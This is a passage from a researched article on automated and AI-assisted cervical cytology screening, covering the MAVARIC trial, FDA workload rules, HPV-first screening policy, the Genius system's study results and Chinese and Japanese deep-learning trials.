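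The MAVARIC researchers recommended against introducing automated reading. Researchers in Scotland reached the opposite conclusion after evaluating about 110,000 ThinPrep samples, randomly assigned to automated or manual reading at six laboratories. High-grade reports were about equally common with the machine (1.45%) and by hand (1.38%). The Scottish evaluation had the advantage of using several laboratories, while MAVARIC used one. But it counted abnormal reports instead of confirmed lesions, and each slide had only one kind of reading. MAVARIC is therefore better evidence on missed disease, though a laboratory with different readers might have got a different result.

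### The slides that nobody needed to read

FocalPoint's oldest and most controversial function, marking slides as needing "no further review," did much better. It marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides, or 22%. MAVARIC's readers examined those slides anyway, so the researchers could see what a laboratory would have missed by not reading them.

| Slides | CIN2+ lesions in all | CIN2+ lesions among slides marked "no further review" |
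|---|---|---|
| All | 321 | 10 (3.1%) |
| Routine screening only | 222 | 2 (0.9%) |

The second row matters more because the FDA had told laboratories to keep high-risk slides out of the system. A laboratory could have skipped more than a fifth of its routine slides and lost less than 1% of the CIN2+ lesions. That rate is based on only two missed lesions, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. It could also be somewhat higher because the count leaves out any lesion that the human readers missed on these slides, and the rankings of another 2,522 slides could not be retrieved.

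The 90-second recheck added almost nothing. It flagged 26 slides that FocalPoint had cleared, and the worst lesion found in those women was CIN1.

The FDA's panel had been most wary of letting AutoPap clear slides unread, but in Manchester this proved safer than guiding the reader. To clear slides, the machine only has to recognize some of the plainly normal ones, and it can pass anything doubtful to a person. In guided reading, it has to find the important cells, and then a tired person has to recognize them.

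A laboratory that wanted only this function would not need the guided microscopes. Kitchener and colleagues advised against guided reading but thought the function deserved further study as a way to save staff time.

### How many slides make a day's work?

The 100-slide limit in American law assumed that a person searched the whole slide. In January 2003 the government said that laboratories using a new device should follow the limit its manufacturer set from a study of productivity. For the ThinPrep machine, that limit was 200 slides in a working day of at least eight hours.

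The study behind the limit followed eight cytotechnologists during the approval trial. Average speeds at the four laboratories were equivalent to 109 to 204 slides in eight hours with the machine, compared with 68 to 80 by hand. But most of the cytotechnologists did not use the machine for eight hours. At the fastest laboratory they averaged 4.5 hours a day, or about 115 slides. Innolitics does not indicate that anyone routinely read 200 slides in a day. The limit assumed that people could maintain their speed from the first few hours through the seventh and eighth.

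Two hundred slides a day was the pace of the quotas that caused outrage in the 1980s. With the machine, a reader working at that pace for eight hours without a break has about six and a half seconds per field. Reading 22 fields is less work than searching a whole slide, but it may be more than half as tiring, because the machine spares the reader only the empty stretches of glass and not the decisions.

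#### The half-slide rule

It was also unclear how to count a slide that a cytotechnologist examined both ways. The FDA clarified this in an alert on July 27, 2010, which Crothers, Darragh and colleagues (2016), in *Trends in Cervical Cytology Screening and Reporting Practices*, describe. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected fields, and as one and a half if a full search follows. If a share *f* of slides needs a full search, the daily limit becomes

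*N* = 100 / (0.5 + *f*)

| Share of slides searched in full | Slides allowed in a day |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 10% | 167 |
| 25% (the median American laboratory in 2010) | 133 |
| 50% | 100 |

This was much stricter than a flat limit of 200, but each full search uses up as much of the day's allowance as two slides read by fields alone. A cytotechnologist under pressure to read more slides therefore has a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is harmless, which is the kind of mistake MAVARIC's reviewers found most often.

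Not every laboratory followed the rule. In the survey by Crothers and colleagues, 74% of laboratories that used the machines and answered the question counted a fields-only slide as half a slide, while 21% counted it as a whole slide, which is more cautious.

#### Speed and mistakes

Tarik Elsheikh, an Indiana pathologist, and his colleagues found in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when people using the ThinPrep machine read more than 100 slides a day, half the number on the machine's label. In another study, cited by Crothers and colleagues, they found that performance generally declined in the second half of the day, though not for every cytotechnologist. Only 5% of surveyed laboratories restricted screening to part of the shift.

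The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per cytotechnologist, counted by the FDA's method, and that nobody screen for more than seven hours. It also asked that future studies measure people over the hours they actually worked instead of extrapolating from shorter sessions. The recommendations did not change the legal maximum. If a quarter of slides need a full search, 70 by the FDA's count is about 93 actual slides, which is still more than people in Cytyc's trial read by hand, but a much smaller gain than the doubling that the original label allowed.

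### Two countries, two decisions

American laboratories began using the new machines without waiting for a trial like MAVARIC. Magee-Womens Hospital in Pittsburgh started using the ThinPrep machine in December 2004 and ran 104,457 tests on it in the first year (Chivukula, Saad and colleagues, 2007, *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)*). The hospital first had each of its 17 cytotechnologists recheck by hand 200 slides they had called normal with the machine.

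In 2010, only 188 of the 582 laboratories surveyed (32%) used a guided system. Crothers and colleagues suspected that these were mainly large laboratories, so the share of smears screened this way was probably higher. The ThinPrep Imaging System was still the standard for comparison when *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* tested a digital successor at a large American laboratory.

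Each country had different evidence when it had to decide. In 2003, an American laboratory director could read a trial in which the machine equaled or outperformed people. MAVARIC appeared eight years later and applied a harder test, whether biopsies would confirm the same number of lesions. But the different reference standards can't fully explain the different results, because people in Manchester also reported fewer abnormal smears with the machine. The manual readers may have been better there. English guidelines allowed only five hours at the microscope a day, while cytotechnologists in Cytyc's trial averaged more than seven when reading by hand.

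In the United States, laboratories could bill guided reading of a liquid-based slide under its own code, and Medicare paid more for it than for manual reading. A laboratory that already used ThinPrep could therefore earn more per slide and read more slides with the same staff, which PAPNET had never offered. For the NHS, which paid for the whole program, a higher fee would only have moved money from one part of the public budget to another. It could benefit from the saved staff time, but would also have to pay to treat any cancers that resulted from missed lesions.

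The machines also suited large commercial laboratories, which had enough slides to keep them in regular use. England might have had to merge smaller laboratories, or send their slides elsewhere for scanning, to use the machines as fully. HPV testing might also soon leave far fewer slides to read, so machines bought for the whole country could have become obsolete before they paid for themselves.

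## Do the AI systems of the 2020s face the same obstacles?

On April 24, 2014, the FDA approved an HPV test as a first screen for cervical cancer. Doctors had used HPV tests since the early 2000s to decide which women with ambiguous (ASCUS) smears needed a colposcopy. Now they could test for the virus first and use the smear only for some of the women who tested positive, so a laboratory could clear most women without looking at their cells. The companies of the 1990s had built their machines for a country where nearly every screened woman had a smear.

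### Testing for the virus first

A smear reveals a lesion only if abnormal cells reach the slide and a person finds and recognizes them. The HPV test copies any viral DNA in the sample until there is enough to detect, so nobody has to search for a cell or decide whether a doubtful nucleus looks cancerous. It also detects infections that have not changed the cells, and most of these infections clear up without treatment. The test is therefore more sensitive than a smear but raises more false alarms.

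FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2014) reports that the approval trial for this test, Roche's cobas, enrolled 42,209 women aged 25 and over at 61 sites. Doctors offered colposcopy to women with an abnormal smear or a positive HPV test, and to about one in 35 of those who were negative on both. Most studies of PAPNET had lacked that last check. Under the approved scheme, women with HPV 16 or 18, the types behind about 70% of cervical cancers, go straight to colposcopy. Women with any of 12 other high-risk types have a smear first to determine whether they need colposcopy.

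Later evidence came from *Cervical Cancer* (2024), by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts. It pooled eight studies of 637,241 women and found that one round of HPV testing detected 80% more cases of CIN3 or cancer than cytology did. In two randomized trials with a second round, women first tested for HPV had 58% and 78% fewer such lesions in that round than women first screened by cytology. This suggests that many of the extra lesions found in the first round would otherwise have persisted.

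#### Policy in 2026

The task force's draft of December 2024, which was still not final in July 2026, recommends a smear every three years from age 21 to 29 and an HPV test every five years from 30 to 65. Women in the older group could instead have a smear every three years or both tests (co-testing) every five years. In January 2026, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, named HPV testing the preferred method. The American Society for Clinical Pathology's *HHS Updates Cervical Cancer Screening Guidelines* (2026) reports that most private insurers must cover the test and any follow-up without charging the patient from January 1, 2027.

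Both documents allow women to collect their own samples. The FDA allowed self-collection in health care settings in May 2024 and approved the first home kit a year later, according to OncoDaily's *New Federal Screening Guidance Expands Cervical Cancer Testing*. HealthDay's *US backs at home HPV testing to boost cervical cancer screening* (2026) reported that most women would still collect their samples in medical settings for now. In the studies the USPSTF reviewed, self-collected samples were 94% to 99% as sensitive for CIN2+ as clinician-collected samples. Offering self-collection raised participation in 40 of 42 trials.

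Self-collection thus helps women who have had no smears at all, the group O'Leary had in mind when he objected to spending money on PAPNET. But a vaginal swab can't replace a Pap smear, so a woman who tests positive usually still has to see a clinician. Steven Fleischman, president of the gynecologists' association ACOG, told epocrates that self-collection needed systems to connect patients to follow-up care.

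England has tested cervical samples for HPV first since 2019, and its laboratories examine the cells only if that test is positive. Since July 2025, it has invited women aged 25 to 49 for screening every five years instead of every three if their last test was negative. The government announced in 2025 that it would offer home testing kits from 2026 to women who had missed their screening.

### Fewer slides, more disease

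HPV testing removes most of the slides a reading machine could process, but the ones that remain are much more likely to contain a lesion. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have a CIN2+ lesion, and an HPV test flags 1,000 women, including 90 of the 100. The laboratory then considers a machine that raises the sensitivity of its reading by ten percentage points and costs $10 a slide:

| | Smear for every woman | Smear after a positive HPV test |
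|---|---|---|
| Slides to read | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Slides from women with a lesion | 1% | 9% |
| Extra lesions found with the machine | 10 | 9 |
| Cost of each extra lesion found | $10,000 | about $1,100 |

The machine detects almost as many extra lesions for a tenth of the total cost. PAPNET's economics might have been very different in this setting.

Two things reduce the advantage. A scanner costs the same however few slides it reads, so $10 a slide may not be possible when the volume falls by 90%. A missed lesion also does less harm than it once did, because doctors usually retest an HPV-positive woman with a normal smear after about a year instead of sending her back to routine screening. The change has been slower in the United States than in England, because US laboratories still read a slide for every woman who has co-testing.

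### The cytology societies' objections

Professional societies have campaigned to keep co-testing. When the task force proposed dropping it in 2017, CLP Magazine (2017) reported that ASCP was urging pathologists and laboratory staff to oppose the plan. The task force reversed its position the next year, and Davey, Goulart and Nayar (2018), in *An advocacy victory*, attributed the change to lobbying by professional organizations and individuals. ASCP's *Major Victory for Women's Health in New Cervical Cancer Recommendations* (2024) also credited advocacy after the latest draft kept all three options.

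Their main medical argument is that some disease tests negative for HPV. ASCP's *Release of the 2020 American Cancer Society Cervical Cancer Screening Guidelines* (2020) cites studies in which 9% to 10% of invasive cancers and 8% to 14% of high-grade lesions were HPV-negative. A woman with such a lesion might then wait five years for her next test. ASCP also pointed out that the United States has no national system to invite women for screening, that most of its laboratories did not yet offer an approved HPV test for primary screening, and that extra referrals could overwhelm colposcopy clinics. It warned that poorer women would suffer most if insurers stopped covering smears.

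CETC's *Response to the 2024 USPSTF Draft Guidelines for Cervical Cancer Screening* (2025), a joint letter from a consortium of cytology organizations, asked for a three-year interval after a self-collected test because long-term American data were scarce. It also noted that nobody checks a self-collected sample under a microscope to see whether it contains enough cells. ASCP (2025) objected to HRSA's plan to call HPV testing "preferred" because many laboratories still could not offer it as a first screen. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), HRSA received 42 comments and adopted the recommendations.

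An HPV test that misses 10 of 100 serious lesions still misses far fewer than a smear alone, which misses about 20 to 50, according to estimates by the British MAVARIC researchers and the American federal review of 1999. HPV-negative disease is therefore a reason to add a smear to the HPV test, but a poor reason to go back to smears alone. If the smear caught half of the 10, co-testing would find 95 lesions instead of 90, but the laboratory would have to read a slide from every woman to find the extra five. The USPSTF found no study that directly compared HPV testing alone with co-testing, so the real gain is unknown.

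The request for a shorter interval after self-collection is reasonable, because the task force had good evidence on accuracy but little on outcomes over five years. The shortage of approved tests is a problem of timing that laboratories can solve. The societies also represent people who read slides for a living. But ASCP itself wrote that most American cases result from a lack of access to screening rather than from faults in the tests, and that is a good argument for home kits.

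### How Genius works

Hologic, by then the maker of ThinPrep, applied in August 2021 to sell a digital successor to the ThinPrep Imaging System. The FDA authorized the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on January 31, 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*. Hologic used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of moderate-risk device and is less demanding than the premarket approval that PAPNET and AutoPap needed.

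FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* explains how the system works. The laboratory prepares a ThinPrep slide with Hologic's own stain and loads it into a scanner. The scanner photographs the whole area of cells at several depths and produces one sharp image of more than 6 billion pixels. A convolutional neural network then searches this image for cells that matter to the diagnosis. Such a network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so it can learn to recognize a feature wherever it appears. PAPNET's network, by contrast, could judge a nucleus only after a simpler program had found and centered it.

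The cytotechnologist sees a gallery of 30 pictures in five rows, with another 30 available on request. The rows correspond to diagnostic categories, and the last one shows any infectious organisms. The whole slide appears beside the gallery, and the cytotechnologist can zoom in on any part of it, whereas PAPNET's users had to go back to the microscope to see a cell in its surroundings. The cytotechnologist must look at the entire gallery, then makes the diagnosis and passes abnormal cases to a pathologist. If they are still uncertain, they have to examine the glass slide. The network does not learn from the slides it processes in use.

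Hologic first tested whether the gallery of pictures contained the right cells. Three cytotechnologists reviewed 30 abnormal slides, each scanned nine times, and found at least one abnormal object in all 810 reviews. In 98% of the reviews, they found one at least as serious as the slide's true diagnosis. However, the typical gallery had 13 abnormal pictures, so most of these slides were probably not the difficult kind with only a few abnormal cells.

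#### The study of 1,994 slides

The main study took place at four American laboratories. At each one, three pairs of readers, each a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, read every slide by ordinary microscope, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, and finally with Genius, at least two weeks apart. An expert panel also read the glass slides, and its readings served as the reference standard. The panel judged about 36% of the slides abnormal, compared with about 4% in ordinary American screening.

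| | Microscope | ThinPrep Imaging System | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ASCUS or worse | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| Sensitivity, LSIL or worse | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Sensitivity, HSIL or worse | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| Specificity, HSIL or worse | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

Hologic advertises Genius's 7.5-point gain in sensitivity for HSIL over the microscope. Almost all of the gain came from one laboratory, where sensitivity rose from 54.4% to 83.8%. At the other three combined, readers identified 528 of 654 HSIL cases with Genius and 524 with microscopes. At one of those three, sensitivity fell from 87.4% to 77.5% with Genius. As with earlier machines, a laboratory's benefit depended heavily on how well its staff read slides without help.

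The gain is also weak evidence that Genius helps readers find lesions they would otherwise miss. Readers called HSIL slides normal in 23 of 762 readings with the microscope and in the same number with Genius. Most of the improvement came from readers calling lesions high-grade instead of something milder, and many of the milder labels would also have led to follow-up. Genius did reduce normal reports on LSIL slides, from 31 of 579 to 11. Readers called cancer slides normal in four of 96 readings with Genius and one with the microscope, too few to show a difference.

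However, readers using Genius also gave more false high-grade reports, about 24 more per 1,000 slides without such a lesion. They may simply have been more willing to call a doubtful cell high-grade. Since the reference standard was another reading of the same slide, the study couldn't show how many of the women had lesions. Readers also always used Genius last, so some may have remembered difficult slides, although the researchers shuffled the order each time.

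The 12 cytotechnologists using the machine still differed greatly in sensitivity, which ranged from 81% to 98% for ASCUS or worse. The one with the highest sensitivity was also the slowest, and flagged more than a quarter of normal slides.

### Trials in China

Some of the largest clinical studies of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in cytology come from China, which has too few trained readers for the women who need screening. *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained on slides from 17,397 women and tested on 10,826 more cases. In community screening, Wang and colleagues found the program as sensitive as senior pathologists (88% compared with 85%), but its specificity was seven points lower, or about 70 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. The program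 was more useful to junior pathologists in hospitals. With its help, their sensitivity rose from 66% to 86% and their specificity from 74% to 84%. It also helped them sort HPV-positive women, the task that laboratories now most need to do.

Xue and colleagues tested another system using a stronger design, a randomized crossover trial. Four pathologists with one to three years of experience read slides from 1,920 women twice, once by microscope and once with the system, in random order and four weeks apart. Sensitivity was 85.7% with the system and 71.3% without it. Specificity was about the same. The typical reading took 31 seconds with the system instead of 175.

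ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports that the system working alone had a sensitivity of 91.8%. Readers using the system therefore dismissed some abnormal slides that it had classified correctly, much as readers in MAVARIC overlooked cells in the fields they were shown. The system's users also rejected some of its false alarms. The reference standard was expert consensus. All the readers were beginners, so the trial doesn't show whether experienced cytotechnologists would benefit as much.

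Only some studies check the AI systems' results against biopsies. *Generalizable Cervical Cancer Screening via Large-scale Pretraining and Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does so for some of its slides. It describes *Smart-CCS*, a system trained on slides from dozens of centers and tested on 3,353 new ones, of which 738 had a biopsy result. Women without a biopsy could still have had a lesion. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (2026) warns that many studies in the field used past slides from a single center and had little outside testing.

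### Letting the machine clear slides

The most ambitious program, which began before these trials, screened about 700,000 women in Hubei province in 2017 and 2018 using a system from the company Landing. Bao, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* that technicians looked only briefly at the slides the system classified as normal. Cytologists fully examined every slide it flagged and a random 10% of the rest.

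Biopsies confirmed 1,088 CIN2+ lesions. Cytologists had called 23 of these cases normal, and the system had called one normal. The comparison is biased toward the system, because people fully checked only a tenth of the slides it had passed. If the rest were similar, the system missed about ten lesions, still fewer than 23, though an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. Several of the researchers worked for Landing, and nobody took biopsies from women whom both methods had cleared.

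A newer system, AICyte, can clear half of all slides without a reader, twice the share that the FDA allowed AutoPap. In *AICyte‐alone capabilities as an independent screener for triaging cervical cytology*, people had originally read 98.8% of the cleared slides as negative. Of the 49 cleared slides originally reported as LSIL or worse, 26 had follow-up, which found nothing more serious than CIN1. The other 23 women had no biopsy result. When people read with AICyte's help, their average time fell from 55 seconds in the first 3,000 cases to 13 seconds in the last 6,000, according to *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening With Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear how much independent checking a person still does at that speed.

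*Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* (Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues, February 2026) describes a Japanese system that photographs a slide in up to 40 layers and classifies its cells in three dimensions. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal slide would score higher than a randomly chosen negative one. At four centers, this was 89% to 97% for HSIL or worse and 86% to 91% for LSIL or worse. The corresponding figure for single cells was above 99% for the main kinds of lesion. The gap is partly due to the old problem that even rare mistakes add up over a slide's many thousands of normal cells.

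HPV testing makes it less useful and more dangerous to let a program clear slides that no person has read. Suppose the program clears half of healthy women's slides and wrongly clears a tenth of those from women with lesions. If 1% of women have a lesion, about one cleared slide in 500 is a mistake. If 9% do, as in the earlier example of HPV-positive women, about one in 50 is. The FDA told laboratories not to use AutoPap on high-risk slides, and in an HPV-first program nearly every slide could count as high-risk. Laboratories define the term for themselves, and 78% of those surveyed in *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied it to smears from women with an untreated abnormal result in the previous year.

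### PAPNET and Genius side by side

| | PAPNET in the 1990s | Genius in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 128 | 30, plus 30 on request and the whole slide |
| Role in the United States | Extra check after a normal reading | First reading |
| Scanning | At the company's centers | In the laboratory |
| Reference standard in the main study | Rereading of old smears from women with known disease | Expert panel's reading |
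| Payment | Mostly by patients | No separate test for the patient to buy |
| Federal workload count | Added to a full reading | Half a slide |

The obstacles that contributed most to PAPNET's failure have largely gone. A laboratory using Genius does not reopen finished reports, mail away its only copy of a specimen or persuade women to pay for a second reading. Genius also saves time. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* reported 70 seconds a case at a large American laboratory, compared with 138 on the older ThinPrep machine. Daily slide handling fell from more than five hours to just over one.

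The workload rule also suits the new system better. A reader who searches the whole slide on the screen still counts it as only half a slide toward the daily limit, so the rule no longer discourages a careful second look unless the reader needs the glass slide. But the rule again permits 200 cases a day, or 144 seconds each over eight hours. The FDA saw no link between speed and accuracy among the study's 12 readers, but they were not working on the study full time, so this is weak evidence about how accurate readers would be at the end of a 200-case day.

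Payment is harder to judge. HRSA's rule will make most private insurers cover screening, but that is different from paying a laboratory more for using AI. The laboratory has to recover the cost of the scanner, the review stations and at least 30 terabytes of storage. Aetna still classed screening by AI as unproven in 2026. In August 2026 Hologic was advertising Genius as the only digital cytology system with FDA clearance, so there was little competition to lower the price for American laboratories.

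Staff are scarce, as they were in 1990. In England, Wilson and colleagues estimated that AI could cut the staff time for reading and reporting slides by almost 70%, according to the British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology*. That figure comes from a model, and the researchers called for trials in working laboratories. HPV testing reduces the same workload by removing slides altogether, so a laboratory that waits may need fewer readers even without buying a machine.

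Even the remaining slides may not be ordinary Pap smears. Laboratories can sort HPV-positive women by the exact type of virus, or with a dual stain that marks cells containing two proteins linked to precancer. The US National Cancer Institute has automated the reading of that stain, and Rowe reported in *Researchers test AI algorithm for cervical cancer screening* that it outperformed the Pap smear as a follow-up to a positive HPV test.
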